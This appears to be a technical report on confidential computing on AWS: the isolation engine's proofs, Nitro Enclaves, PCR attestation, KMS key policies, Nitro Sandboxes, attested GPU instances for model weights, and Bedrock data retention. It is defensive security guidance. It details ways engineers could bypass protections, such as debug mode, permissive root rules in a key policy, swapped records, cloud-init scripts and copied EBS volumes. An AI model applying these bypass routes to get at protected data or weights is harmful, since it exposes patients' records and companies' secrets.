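The specifications could be wrong as well. Isabelle can check that the code meets a specification, but people have to decide whether the specification describes what customers need. The University of Washington article says AWS generated runnable code from its specifications to "test conformance", presumably by comparing how that code and the real system behave. This should catch many mistakes in the model, but it can miss those in cases the tests don't cover.

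### Whether outsiders can check it

In June 2026 Saidi wrote that AWS planned to make the engine's source code and proofs available to third parties for independent review. As of December 5, 2026, AWS does not appear to have done so. The plan does not commit AWS to publishing the code, since AWS could fulfill it by showing the code to a few chosen firms under a confidentiality agreement.

AWS released AutoCorrode, the general-purpose tools behind the proof, as open source in 2025. It has also published a white paper on the engine, which Wilson describes as "open for public review", and gave researchers exercises based on the real code in a tutorial at PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference. Experts can use this material to judge the method, but they would need the full code and proofs to confirm the result.

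Reviewers could easily check the proof itself once they had it. According to the University of Washington article, an ordinary laptop could run the quarter-million-line version in half an hour. Reviewers could then spend their time on the specifications, the definition of the observer and the permitted exceptions.

Even with the source code, a customer could not currently confirm that a server runs the version covered by AWS's proof. Chong and Dockins, in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, describe the engine as always on for Graviton5 instances, so a customer can infer from the instance type that it should be running. NitroTPM attests the software inside the customer's instance, but the engine runs beneath the instance. AWS has announced no way for customers to see a measurement of the engine.

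To make this checkable, AWS would have to publish code that outsiders could compile into exactly the same program, include that program's hash in a signed report to the customer, and repeat both steps for every update. Saidi says AWS will maintain the proofs as it adds features, but customers currently can't tell whether an update reached their server before AWS finished proving it.

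## Using a Nitro Enclave, which has no GPU

AWS customers cannot measure the isolation engine, but they can attest their own programs. One way is to use a Nitro Enclave, a small virtual machine that is split off from an EC2 instance and that the instance's administrators cannot access. The company could use an enclave to keep the hospitals' patient records from its own engineers. But an enclave has no GPU, so it would run the 140 GB model too slowly for a live service. For an AI company, enclaves are mostly useful for tasks other than running the model.

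### What the parent instance gives up

An enclave gets its processors and memory from an ordinary EC2 instance, called its parent. According to *Nitro Enclaves* in the Linux kernel documentation, a driver in the parent's operating system sets aside memory and whole processor cores, then has the Nitro Hypervisor start the enclave as a second virtual machine with them. The parent cannot use them again until the enclave shuts down. The parent always keeps its first core, and the enclave needs at least 64 MiB of memory. All the enclave's cores and memory must come from one NUMA node, which is a group of cores and the memory closest to them, often one processor chip and its memory modules.

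The parent and the enclave run as separate virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor keeps the parent out of the enclave's memory, much as it keeps one AWS customer out of another's. An engineer with full administrator rights on the parent can shut the enclave down but cannot look inside it. AWS allows up to four enclaves per parent and charges nothing extra for them (AWS, 2025).

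The enclave's only link to the outside is a vsock, a local socket that carries data to and from the parent. The enclave has no disk, network connection or login, any of which could give an administrator a way in or a faulty program somewhere to leak data.

An enclave has no GPU because it receives only processor cores and memory from its parent instance. Many of AWS's AI instances can be parents, including the P5 and P6-B300 types with NVIDIA GPUs and the Trn2 type with Trainium chips, but the GPUs and AI chips stay with the parent. To use them, the enclave would have to pass the decrypted weights back over the vsock, and an engineer on the parent could copy the weights. So an enclave on a GPU instance cannot protect the weights while the GPU is using them.

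### From a program to a decrypted record

Suppose a hospital wants the company to remove names and addresses from a patient record before the record reaches the GPU instance. AWS recommends splitting the work among a data owner, an application developer and an administrator for the parent instance. The data owner controls the KMS key, and the administrator should not be able to change the key's policy. The hospital can be the data owner and keep the key in its own AWS account, and the company can fill the other two roles.

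The hospital first gets a data key from KMS, encrypts the record with it, and uploads the record along with an encrypted copy of the data key. The rest goes like this:

1. The company packages its program as a Docker image, a standard bundle of a program and the files it needs. An AWS tool converts the bundle into an enclave image file, adding a Linux kernel, a boot command and some startup programs.
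2. The tool prints three measurements of the file. The hospital inspects the program, builds the same image itself and checks that its measurements match.
3. The hospital writes a key policy that allows decryption only by an enclave with those measurements.
4. A company engineer starts the enclave and chooses how many cores and how much memory it gets. The parent copies the image file into the reserved memory, and the hypervisor boots it.
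5. The program in the enclave creates a pair of keys and requests an attestation document from the hypervisor. The document contains the measurements and the program's public key, with a signature that traces back to AWS's root certificate.
6. The parent downloads the encrypted record and data key and passes them to the enclave. The enclave sends the encrypted data key and the attestation document to KMS through a relay program on the parent. KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with the policy. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The parent relays this reply but cannot read it.
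7. The enclave decrypts the data key with its private key, decrypts the record with the data key, and removes the names and addresses.
8. The enclave returns the cleaned record over the vsock, and the parent forwards it to the GPU instance.

The company's engineers can read the record after step 8, so the protection depends on how well the record was cleaned. The procedure also relies on AWS, which signs the attestation document and runs KMS.

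The measurements sit in numbered platform configuration registers, or PCRs. ATA Network's *AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a third-party guide, lists six of them:

| Register | What it identifies | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The whole enclave image | With any change to the measured software |
| PCR1 | The Linux kernel and startup files | With a new kernel or startup program |
| PCR2 | The application | With each new version of the company's program |
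| PCR3 | The parent's IAM role, which is its set of AWS permissions | If the company moves the enclave to a parent with another role |
| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID | With each new parent |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image | Only with a new signing certificate |

Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), part of a series by a security consultancy, gives the formula for PCR0:

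PCR0 = H(*z* ‖ H(kernel ‖ boot command ‖ startup files ‖ application files))

H is the hash function SHA-384, *z* is a string of 48 zero bytes, and ‖ means joining one piece of data to the next. The formula does not mark where one piece ends and the next begins, so someone could move bytes from the start of the application files to the end of the startup files without changing PCR0. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this, but recommends also checking PCR1 and PCR2, since either would reveal the move.

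A shortened key policy for the hospital might look like this, with an invented account number, role and hashes:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/record-cleaner"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "7c1e...",
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR1": "b940...",
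    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR2": "03fa...",
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR3": "e58d..."
  }}
}
```

The "Principal" line names the role that may request decryption, and the "Condition" lists the measurements that must accompany the request. If an engineer used the same role to call KMS directly from the parent, the call would fail because, according to AWS, a request without an attestation document cannot meet the condition.

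With exact measurements, the hospital has to approve new values each time the company fixes a bug. A policy based on PCR8 avoids this by accepting any image the company has signed. The hospital would then be trusting whoever holds the signing key, and it would still accept old signed versions, including any with known flaws.

### How fast an enclave could run a language model

To generate one token, a conventional language model has to read all its weights from memory once. For a single request, this sets an upper limit on speed:

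tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

AWS does not seem to publish a memory bandwidth for enclaves, but the hardware details in *Confidential LLM Inference* allow an estimate for a similar server. The test machine had two Intel Xeon Gold 6530 processors. Each processor has eight memory channels, and each channel makes 4.8 billion 8-byte transfers per second, so the peak bandwidth per processor is 8 × 8 × 4.8 = 307 GB per second. An enclave on such a machine could not also use the second processor's bandwidth, because of the rule about NUMA nodes.

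Real programs rarely reach the peak, so the table also shows the result at 200 GB per second, a guess at what a program might sustain.

| Model | Data read per token | Limit at 307 GB/s | Limit at 200 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's 70 billion parameters, two bytes each | 140 GB | 2.2 tokens/s | 1.4 tokens/s |
| The same model, compressed to one byte each | 70 GB | 4.4 tokens/s | 2.9 tokens/s |
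| 7 billion parameters, two bytes each | 14 GB | 22 tokens/s | 14 tokens/s |
| 8 billion parameters, one byte each | 8 GB | 38 tokens/s | 25 tokens/s |
| 30 billion parameters, of which each token uses 3 billion, two bytes each | 6 GB | 51 tokens/s | 33 tokens/s |

At the peak rate, a 300-token summary would take more than two minutes with the company's full 140 GB model and about eight seconds with the 8 GB model. *Confidential LLM Inference* sets the slowest acceptable speed at 200 milliseconds per token, or five tokens a second, because people read at about that pace. Newer processors have faster memory, but even with twice the bandwidth, the 140 GB model would be too slow to meet this standard. A B200 GPU has roughly 25 times the bandwidth of the Xeon.

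The last row of the table is a mixture-of-experts model. Such models use only some of their weights for each token, so they suit an enclave better than other models of the same size. The enclave still needs enough memory to hold all the weights, which take up 60 GB in this example.

There appears to be no published speed test of a language model inside a Nitro Enclave. The closest evidence is in *Confidential LLM Inference*, which tested models on CPUs with Intel's TEEs. Llama2 with 7 billion parameters stayed well under the target of 200 milliseconds per token, but the 70-billion version missed it even with both processors. On one processor, Intel's TDX reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7% compared with an unprotected machine. An enclave's overhead could be different, but the memory limit would still apply.

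The limit is less strict for overnight jobs, because a server can process many requests in a batch and read the weights once for all of them. Total output rises, even though each answer is still slow. In the tests of the 7-billion-parameter model, throughput kept rising up to a batch size of 64 with one-byte weights and about 512 with two-byte weights.

Long prompts, such as the hospitals' records, reduce the CPU's cost advantage over a confidential GPU. At a batch size of four, doubling the prompt length turned the CPU's 86% cost advantage over a confidential H100 into a 10% disadvantage.

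AWS has still promoted running language models in enclaves. *Large language model inference over confidential data using AWS Nitro Enclaves* (Miles, d'Aliberti and Kovba, 2024) describes a design by AWS and Leidos, a defence and technology contractor. AWS labels the post "for educational purposes only" and warns against using the design in production without further controls. Prowler, a maker of cloud security software, goes further in *Your LLM Runs in a Nitro Enclave. Who's Checking the Enclave?* and calls enclaves "the default answer" for protecting model weights on AWS, but the arithmetic makes that hard to believe for large models.

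### Work that suits an enclave

An enclave is well suited to removing identifiers from records. A small model or a set of rules can find names, addresses and record numbers, and an enclave is fast enough to run either. The program could replace each name with a code, such as "Patient 417", and put the name back when the summary returns. The GPU instance would then never receive the names. The records would still not be anonymous, because a rare diagnosis and a date may be enough to identify someone.

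An enclave loses everything in memory when it stops, and AWS supplies no built-in way to save data securely. To keep the list that links codes to names, the program would have to encrypt it and give it to the parent to store. The program can get a new data key for this from KMS, with the same attestation check as before. KMS's ordinary Encrypt command does not support that check.

Holding keys needs even less computing power. ACINQ, which runs nodes for cryptocurrency payments, keeps the private keys that control its funds in enclaves, according to its co-founder's testimonial on an AWS page. An AI company could also use an enclave to hold the key that signs its software releases, so that no engineer could copy it. The enclave would sign a release only under certain conditions.

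Small models other than language models can also work. *Running AI-ML Object Detection Model to Process Confidential Data using Nitro Enclaves*, by Awad, Taylor and Desaulniers, describes one that recognises objects in images.

An enclave can also act as a gateway to a model that runs elsewhere. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), a program in an enclave receives the user's encrypted request and opens its own encrypted connection to an outside model provider. The parent forwards traffic in both directions but can't read it. The model provider still sees the prompt, so the gateway protects the prompt only in transit. The paper's detailed speed measurements come from an Apple computer and leave out the time it takes to move data in and out of an enclave.

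If the company did put a secret model in an enclave, it would have to keep the weights out of the image file, because an engineer can open that file on the parent. The enclave should receive the weights encrypted and get the key from KMS, as with the hospital's data key. Memory could also run short, because the enclave's file system uses the same memory as its programs. A program that saves the weights as a file and then loads them may need room for two copies. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a Trail of Bits post on ways to attack enclaves, puts the space for files at about 40 to 50% of total memory.

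### Mistakes that expose the data

Most of the mistakes that Trail of Bits describes are in the customer's own code and settings, and such mistakes can expose an enclave's secrets even if its isolation is perfect.

The simplest mistake is leaving debug mode on. Developers need it during testing because it lets them read the enclave's console from the parent instance. In production, an engineer could read anything the program prints there, perhaps including part of a patient record. AWS sets every measurement of a debug enclave to zero, so the enclave cannot pass a proper attestation check. But a developer might remove the check to get a test working and forget to restore it. Prowler has added 11 automated checks for confidential computing on AWS, including one for enclaves in debug mode.

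A key policy can also let people bypass attestation. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), on the connection to KMS, gives an example policy with two rules. The first allows every KMS operation for the account's "root", and the second allows decryption only by an enclave with the right PCR0. The first rule lets the account's administrators give any role access to the key through that role's own permissions, although "root" seems to mean only the account's owner. An engineer with such a role can decrypt the records without an enclave, because a request needs only one rule that allows it. This mistake is easy to make because AWS gives a new key much the same rule when the customer does not supply a policy. The customer should name a specific administrator for the key and deny that administrator the right to decrypt.

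This mistake matters to the hospitals if the company owns the key. An engineer could decrypt their records directly through KMS, even if the hospitals checked the enclave's measurements and found the right program. Trail of Bits suggests putting a hash of the key policy in the enclave image, having the enclave check the policy before it uses the key, and forbidding everyone from changing the policy. Even then, the company could ask AWS support to restore access to the key. A hospital that owns its key does not have this problem. Alternatively, the hospital could check the attestation document itself and send records over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

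Matching measurements also prove little if nobody has examined the software behind them. In 2024 Trail of Bits compared copies of the startup files that AWS supplies for enclave images. The Linux kernel on an EC2 instance was identical to the one in AWS's public code repository, but the startup program and the driver that requests attestation documents differed, and versions built from source matched neither copy. Such differences can arise innocently when someone compiles the same code with different tools, but customers still had to investigate the files or trust AWS's copies.

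#### Input from the parent

Trail of Bits advises developers to assume that an attacker controls the parent's whole operating system. Everything the enclave receives passes through the parent, including the records, the replies from KMS and its own AWS credentials. Encryption hides the records' contents but does not stop the parent from delivering the wrong records.

Suppose the parent stores encrypted records for two patients, Ana and Ben, each with its encrypted data key. The enclave requests Ana's record, but a dishonest engineer supplies Ben's record and data key instead. KMS decrypts the key because the request comes from the right enclave. The program then processes Ben's record as Ana's, so Ana's doctor could receive a summary of Ben's illness.

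A KMS feature called encryption context can prevent this. The hospital attaches a label such as "patient: Ana" when it creates the data key, and KMS decrypts the key only if the request has the same label. The enclave must choose the label itself, because if it accepts one from the parent, the engineer can swap the label too.

The parent can also try to substitute a different KMS key. If the enclave uses a key that the engineer controls, the engineer can decrypt whatever the enclave saves. Trail of Bits recommends writing the key's full identifier into the image, where the measurements cover it, and having the enclave compare it with the identifier in each KMS reply.

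That comparison works only if the parent cannot alter the reply. The attestation document is not tied to the rest of a request, so a parent that could change messages could change the request to use another key and then edit KMS's reply. To prevent this, the enclave has to start its own TLS connection (the encryption secure websites use) and carry its own list of trusted certificates. AWS's standard enclave tools set up an encrypted session from the enclave to KMS, but a developer who writes a replacement could get this wrong.

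KMS accepts attestation documents up to five minutes old, so a parent that obtains one can also reuse it within that time. The parent cannot read the replies, because KMS encrypts them for the enclave, but it might save one and deliver it later to confuse the program. A hospital that checks the document itself can rule out stale copies with a fresh challenge.

Like any service that takes input from strangers, the program also needs protection against malformed data. A bug that lets an attacker run code in one part of an enclave exposes everything in it, so the program should be small. Its error messages should reveal little, and it should not take noticeably longer to process some secrets than others, because the parent can time its answers very precisely.

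### Nitro Sandboxes

Enclaves take a lot of work to use because developers have to build a special image, move all data through a vsock and manage the parent instance themselves. According to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026), AWS launched an easier alternative, Nitro Sandboxes, on November 9, 2026. It is for customers who run software in containers, which are packages that normally share one operating system kernel. A flaw in the kernel can let one container break into another, which is a particular worry with AI agents that write and run their own code.

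A sandbox puts a container, or a small group of them, in its own virtual machine with its own kernel. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*, explains that, like an enclave, this machine runs beside the parent instance, not inside it. Customers of EKS, AWS's Kubernetes service, can turn on sandboxes with one line of configuration, without changing their programs. AWS charges only for the underlying instance.

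A sandbox can run in one of two modes. Isolated mode protects the parent and its other containers from whatever runs in the sandbox, as a customer needs when running an agent's untested code. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the parent's administrators. KMS can release a key to a confidential sandbox after checking its attestation, so the company could run its record cleaner there with much the same protection as in an enclave.

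Before it does, the company should find out what administrators can still do in confidential mode. Cross writes that they cannot read the sandbox's memory, but that standard Kubernetes commands still work, including one that runs commands inside a container. If that command works in confidential mode, an administrator could use it to read the records. According to Cross, sandboxed programs can also make outgoing network connections, so the company would need network rules to stop a faulty program from sending records elsewhere.

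Sandboxes cannot directly control a GPU on their parent either, because they have no GPU passthrough, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). Customers can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor. They also get half the computing power on instances where each core runs two threads, presumably because AWS leaves one thread idle to prevent leaks between sandboxes.

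The large model therefore has to run on the GPU instance itself, outside any enclave or sandbox. The company would need to lock down and attest the whole instance to keep its engineers from accessing the weights. AWS (2025) supports this through NitroTPM and Attestable AMIs.

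## Releasing model weights only to an attested GPU instance

The company wants to run its 140 GB model on eight GPUs without letting its own engineers copy the weights. It can do this with EC2 Instance Attestation, which AWS has offered since September 2025. The company builds a machine image that nobody can log in to, and AWS KMS releases the key for the weights only to an instance that started from that image. This protects the weights well from the company's own staff but much less from AWS, which signs all the attestation evidence. That evidence also does not cover the GPUs.

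AWS brought the attestation features of Nitro Enclaves to ordinary instances instead of adding GPUs to enclaves. In Kazuya's transcript of AWS's 2025 conference talk, product manager William Yap explains that AI customers wanted fast networking and storage as well as GPUs, and that an enclave with all of these would start to look like an ordinary instance. An instance gets its measurements from NitroTPM, a virtual version of the security chip that records what a computer loads at startup. The instance starts from an Attestable AMI, a machine image whose measurements the customer can calculate in advance.

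Most of AWS's recent AI instances support NitroTPM. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists the P5, P6-B200, P6-B300 and P6e-GB200 types with NVIDIA GPUs, the smaller G5 to G7e types, and Trainium2 instances. It does not list P4, P6e-GB300 or any Trainium3 type, so customers should check the current list before planning around a particular GPU. NitroTPM does not work on bare-metal instances.

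### How one number identifies a whole image

An enclave starts from a single file, which the hypervisor can hash all at once, but a GPU server starts in stages from a disk of many gigabytes. Attestable AMIs therefore use a chain of hashes, in which each stage contains the hash of the next.

A Linux feature called dm-verity divides the root file system, which holds the operating system and programs, into blocks. It hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until one root hash remains. The build tool writes the root hash into the kernel command line, the settings that Linux receives when it starts. It then packs the command line, the kernel and some startup files into one program, called a unified kernel image (UKI). When the instance boots, NitroTPM hashes the UKI and records the result in register PCR4.

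If an engineer changes one line of the serving program so that it saves patient records, the block containing that line gets a new hash, which changes the root hash, then the UKI, then PCR4. If the engineer keeps the old UKI with the changed disk, PCR4 stays the same, but the kernel rejects the altered block because it no longer matches the root hash.

A second register, PCR12, records the command line that the UKI receives from outside. If the key policy doesn't check PCR12, an engineer might start the genuine UKI with different settings, such as the root hash of another file system. AWS says that customers using standard boot must check PCR12 together with PCR4. But the sample key policy in AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* checks only PCR4, so a customer who copies it unchanged may not be protected against this.

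The measurements describe the instance at startup. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that any change that survives a restart would alter the measurements, and KMS would then withhold the key. The root file system is therefore read-only. Programs can still write temporary files, but the instance keeps these in memory and loses them when it restarts.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

The procedure uses four keys:

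| Key | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | The company while it encrypts the weights, then the instance while it decrypts them | Encrypts the 140 GB file |
| KMS key | AWS KMS, under a policy that the company writes | Encrypts the data key |
| Instance key pair | The instance, which keeps the private half in memory | Lets KMS send the data key to this instance only |
| Attestation signing key | AWS | Signs the attestation document |

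For the company's model, the steps are:

1. **Encrypt the weights.** On a machine it trusts, the company gets a data key from KMS and encrypts the file. It uploads the encrypted file to S3, AWS's file storage service, with an encrypted copy of the data key, and deletes the plain copy.
2. **Describe the image.** The company starts from AWS's sample description, which is based on Amazon Linux 2023 and leaves out remote login. It adds NVIDIA's driver, the serving program, and a small loader that will fetch and decrypt the weights. AWS also recommends a firewall inside the instance, and an interface that accepts only authenticated and logged requests.
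3. **Build it and record the measurements.** An open-source tool called KIWI NG builds the disk image. An AWS tool calculates the expected values of PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12 and saves them in a file. The company uploads the image and registers it as an AMI with NitroTPM enabled.
4. **Bind the key to the image.** The company adds the measurements to the KMS key's policy.
5. **Boot.** The company launches an eight-GPU instance from the AMI. AWS's firmware starts the UKI, NitroTPM records the measurements, and the kernel opens the file system.
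6. **Attest.** The loader creates the instance key pair and requests an attestation document. The document contains the measurements and the public key, and the Nitro Hypervisor signs it.
7. **Get the data key.** The loader sends KMS the document and the encrypted data key. KMS checks them and replies as it would to an enclave.
8. **Load the model.** The loader decrypts the weights in memory, copies them to the GPUs and erases the data key.

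The condition in step 4 looks like this, with invented values:

```json
"Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
  "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": "5d2f...",
  "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR12": "91ac..."
}}
```

The weights are not part of the image, so PCR4 does not identify them. The loader can add them to the record by hashing the file and extending another register, such as PCR15:

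new PCR15 = H(old PCR15 ‖ H(weights))

H is SHA-384 and ‖ is concatenation, as in the enclave formula. Because each new value depends on the old one, a program can update the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. Anyone who knows the hash of the approved weights can then confirm that the loader recorded that hash.

Two AWS engineers demonstrated the procedure at the 2025 conference, according to Kazuya's transcript of their talk. They used a version of Mistral 7B of about 4 GB, on a G5 instance with an NVIDIA A10G GPU. The company's file is 35 times as large and would need several GPUs, but the key exchange would be the same.

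The procedure protects only the copy of the weights that the instance loads, so the company still has to find and secure the copies left over from training. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference similarly covers the model only while it is answering requests, and names insecure backups as a separate risk.

### What the hospitals can check

KMS checks the instance on the company's behalf. The hospitals, however, want to know whether the program that receives their records might keep them or show them to the company. They can also request an attestation document, but they have to write or buy the software that checks it.

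A hospital would send the instance a fresh challenge (a nonce), then check the attestation document's signature against AWS's published root certificate and compare its measurements with the expected values. According to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, the hospital must turn off checks against certificate revocation lists, so it won't learn from them if AWS has withdrawn a certificate. Enclave documents trace back to the same root but use the register numbers differently, so the hospital's software should also confirm which kind of document it has received.

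The hospital also needs to know that its connection ends inside the attested instance. Otherwise an engineer could run a second server that collects the records and forwards a genuine attestation document from the attested instance. To prevent this, the instance can create a key pair for encrypted connections and put the public key, or a hash of it, in the document. The hospital should send records only over a connection that uses that key pair. This doesn't work if a load balancer decrypts the traffic before it reaches the instance.

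A matching measurement is useful only if a hospital knows what the software does. The company could give the hospitals its source code and image description, since its secret is the weights. They would then build the image themselves and compare the results. That requires a build process that produces exactly the same file each time. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Samples* offers one based on Nix, a build system, and describes the resulting images as "bit-by-bit reproducible". In the conference talk, AWS's engineers named this reproducibility as an advantage of Nix over KIWI NG. If the company also wants to keep its serving code secret, the hospitals will need an outside reviewer they trust.

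The hospitals cannot see the company's KMS policy, but that policy protects the weights. The security of the hospitals' records depends on the program and on the connection to it.

AWS's engineers also proposed running the instance in the AWS account of whoever supplies the data. A hospital would launch the company's image in its own account, and the company's KMS key would release the weights only if the measurements matched. The records would stay in the hospital's account, and the hospital could block outgoing connections it did not approve. The company would then rely on the image to keep the hospital's administrators away from the weights. This seems the better choice for a large hospital with very sensitive records, but each hospital would need its own GPU server.

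### How the evidence compares with a confidential GPU's

The NitroTPM attestation document has no field for a GPU, although Yap told his audience that NitroTPM measures "everything about that EC2 instance" and placed the GPU inside the instance's protected boundary. The document contains register values, a timestamp, certificates, the identifier of the issuing hypervisor module, and optional fields for a public key, a nonce and other data. The table compares the document with the reports from a confidential virtual machine and its GPU.

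| Part of the system | NitroTPM document | Confidential GPU reports |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware of the virtual machine | Constant values, whatever the version | Measurement signed by the CPU |
| Kernel and startup settings | PCR4 and PCR12 | Included if the customer's image supports it |
| Root file system | Covered by the chain of hashes | Covered if the customer builds a similar chain |
| Model weights | Only if the loader adds them | Only if the loader adds them |
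| Changes in memory after startup | Not included | Not included |
| GPU firmware and security mode | Not included | Measurement signed by the GPU |
| Hypervisor | No measurement; the signature implies that it is Nitro | No measurement needed for privacy, because it sees only ciphertext |

The constant values in the first row are in PCR0 and PCR1, which normally identify the firmware. AWS holds them constant so that it can update the early boot code without breaking customers' key policies, but this also prevents customers from telling when the firmware changes. Malicious firmware could presumably start the genuine UKI and then tamper with it in memory, and the attestation document would look normal. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists the BIOS among the components measured into PCR0, so Google's customers can at least notice a change.

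The missing GPU evidence leaves a similar gap. The image's measurements cover NVIDIA's driver, including firmware files that the driver loads onto the GPU, but they don't cover firmware stored on the card or show what the GPU is running. If an earlier customer had somehow left altered firmware on the card, the attestation document would not change. This matters little for keeping out the company's engineers, who can't reach the GPU of an instance they can't log in to, but it matters more to a customer who worries about AWS, the hardware supply chain or previous tenants.

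The two kinds of evidence also have different signers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a virtual TPM depends on the hypervisor beneath it, and that a compromised host can undermine the TPM's isolation. A malicious Nitro Hypervisor could sign a false document, although it could also read the weights directly from memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a report signed with a key rooted in the processor. The cloud operator can't forge that report without breaking the chip's protection or obtaining a signing key.

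Confidential GPUs also leave some components unverified. The security firm CENSUS tested attestation on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. The main procedures worked as expected, but CENSUS could not independently verify the firmware they depend on, and it found that the signing process concentrates trust in the vendors. Customers get their evidence from Intel and NVIDIA, and only those companies can fully inspect the components it covers.

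### Ways the protection can fail

Attestation confirms that an instance started from a particular image. An unsafe image will still pass, because the company has recorded its measurements as the ones to accept.

Remote login is the most obvious example. AWS's *Sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description* removes the SSH server, the agent for AWS's Session Manager, EC2 Instance Connect and the serial console. It also removes cloud-init, an easily overlooked program that runs scripts supplied by whoever launches the instance. An engineer could use such a script to copy the weights without changing the image or PCR4. A serving program that downloads code or settings at startup has the same weakness. The KMS logs would look normal in all these cases, so someone has to read the image description and try each route into a test instance to find the problem.

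AWS's demonstration application has this flaw by design. Developers following its instructions log in to the instance, and AWS warns in a note that the demonstration does not show how to build an isolated environment. The demonstration also lets the instance's role change the KMS key policy, so a company should not copy those permissions into production.

The key policy is itself a weak point. An administrator who can edit it can delete the condition on measurements, decrypt the data key on an ordinary computer, and put the condition back. KMS also has "grants", which, according to AWS, add permissions without changing the key policy, so an administrator who can create a grant may be able to bypass a policy that looks correct. An explicit rule that denies decryption without the right measurements would override grants, but anyone who can edit the rule could remove it. The company should put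 the key in a separate AWS account that the engineers who run the model cannot administer, and require two people to approve any change.

Unlike an unsafe image, this kind of tampering shows up in CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, which records policy changes, new grants and requests to decrypt. For a request with a NitroTPM document, the log also includes the measurements. The company should set an alarm for any use of the key that is logged without measurements. The log does not prevent theft, though, and the alarm may arrive after the data key has been stolen.

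Software updates cause a more visible failure. Each new driver or bug fix changes PCR4, and if the company forgets to update the key policy, new instances will start but KMS will not release the key to them. The company can avoid an outage by adding the new measurements before the update and removing the old ones once every instance runs the new image. If it never removes them, an engineer could start an old image with a known flaw and still get the weights.

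AWS offers an alternative based on Secure Boot, which lets the firmware run only boot software signed with an approved certificate. PCR7 contains a hash of the Secure Boot policy and stays the same when the company signs a new image with the same certificate. As with an enclave policy based on PCR8, the company no longer has to approve each update in KMS, but old images still pass the check. To block them, it must issue a new certificate, update the policy and rebuild its images. The signing key needs as much protection as the KMS policy.

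The last of these mistakes happens after a successful attestation, when the loader saves the decrypted weights to an EBS volume, perhaps to speed up the next restart. An engineer with the right AWS permissions can then copy that volume, attach the copy to another instance and read the file. An unencrypted volume also falls outside AWS's promise about operator access. The attestation document and the KMS log would both look normal, so to find the mistake the company would have to examine the loader's code or look for unexpected volumes and copies in its account.

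Ordinary EBS encryption does not solve this, because AWS decrypts the volume for any instance the engineer has permission to attach it to. The loader should keep the plain weights in memory. If it has to save them, it should do its own disk encryption, using a key that KMS releases only to the attested image. AWS's samples include a PostgreSQL database that works this way. Crash reports should be handled as carefully, since they can include a copy of the program's memory, which may contain both weights and patient records.

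An attacker might also exploit a bug in the serving program while it is running. The attestation document reflects the boot process and whatever programs have added to the registers, so a compromised instance could still present valid measurements. Frequent restarts would remove malicious code that exists only in memory, but would not undo any earlier theft.

### Models that AWS serves through Amazon Bedrock

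A hospital could also buy its summaries from Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from AWS and other companies through an API. The hospital would have no server to build or attest. But AWS would run the serving software as well as the hardware, taking over the company's role in the example.

The serving software is called Mantle. Its lead engineer, Anthony Liguori, says in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025) that AWS has excluded "any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data", including prompts and answers. Mantle has no SSH, Session Manager or serial console, and AWS must sign and verify each update before deployment. The parts that handle weights and prompts run on instances with EC2 Instance Attestation. Prompts reach Mantle over an encrypted connection, and the models run in an account that their developers cannot access.

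AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* extends the claim to every Bedrock model. Bedrock has two endpoints, the addresses customers send requests to. Both use the Mantle engine, although only one has "mantle" in its name.

AWS has described a design for Mantle that is much the same as the one the company should build for itself. It is a better starting point than a server that staff can log in to, but the hospital can check far less of it. AWS builds the Mantle image, chooses the approved measurements and decides whether an instance passes. Liguori does not describe how a customer could request Mantle's attestation document, and AWS does not appear to publish the measurements or the source code. The hospital can verify that it has an encrypted connection to an AWS address, but not which program is at the other end. Mantle also seems to have had no public outside review. Liguori says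 AWS will provide more "transparency and assurance", but gives no details.

If a company put its own weights on Bedrock, attestation might stop an AWS engineer from loading them into unapproved software, but AWS would decide which software to approve. AWS's Service Terms may not protect the weights either, because it is unclear whether the operator-access clause covers instances that AWS runs for Bedrock.

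#### Data that Bedrock keeps

Bedrock could have "zero operator access" and still keep some prompts, because a service can store data as part of its normal operation even if no employee can log in to the servers.

This became a practical issue in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock with a data-retention requirement. Anthropic's help page says the change affects organisations that previously used Claude with zero data retention, including through Bedrock, and gives these models' greater capabilities as the reason. AWS added a "provider_data_share" setting which, according to AWS's *Data retention*, lets Bedrock keep a customer's data and share it with the model's developer.

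Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* criticised AWS for introducing the setting without warning. One command, which a hospital's security team might not have known about, could change it for a whole account. Anthropic would then hold the prompts and answers from affected models for 30 days.

For some models, AWS stores the data itself for up to 30 days and does not share it with the developer, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS retains no data for eligible customers of the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme until December 31, 2026. After that date, it will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS plans to let customers in the programme use their own encryption keys and storage for this data.

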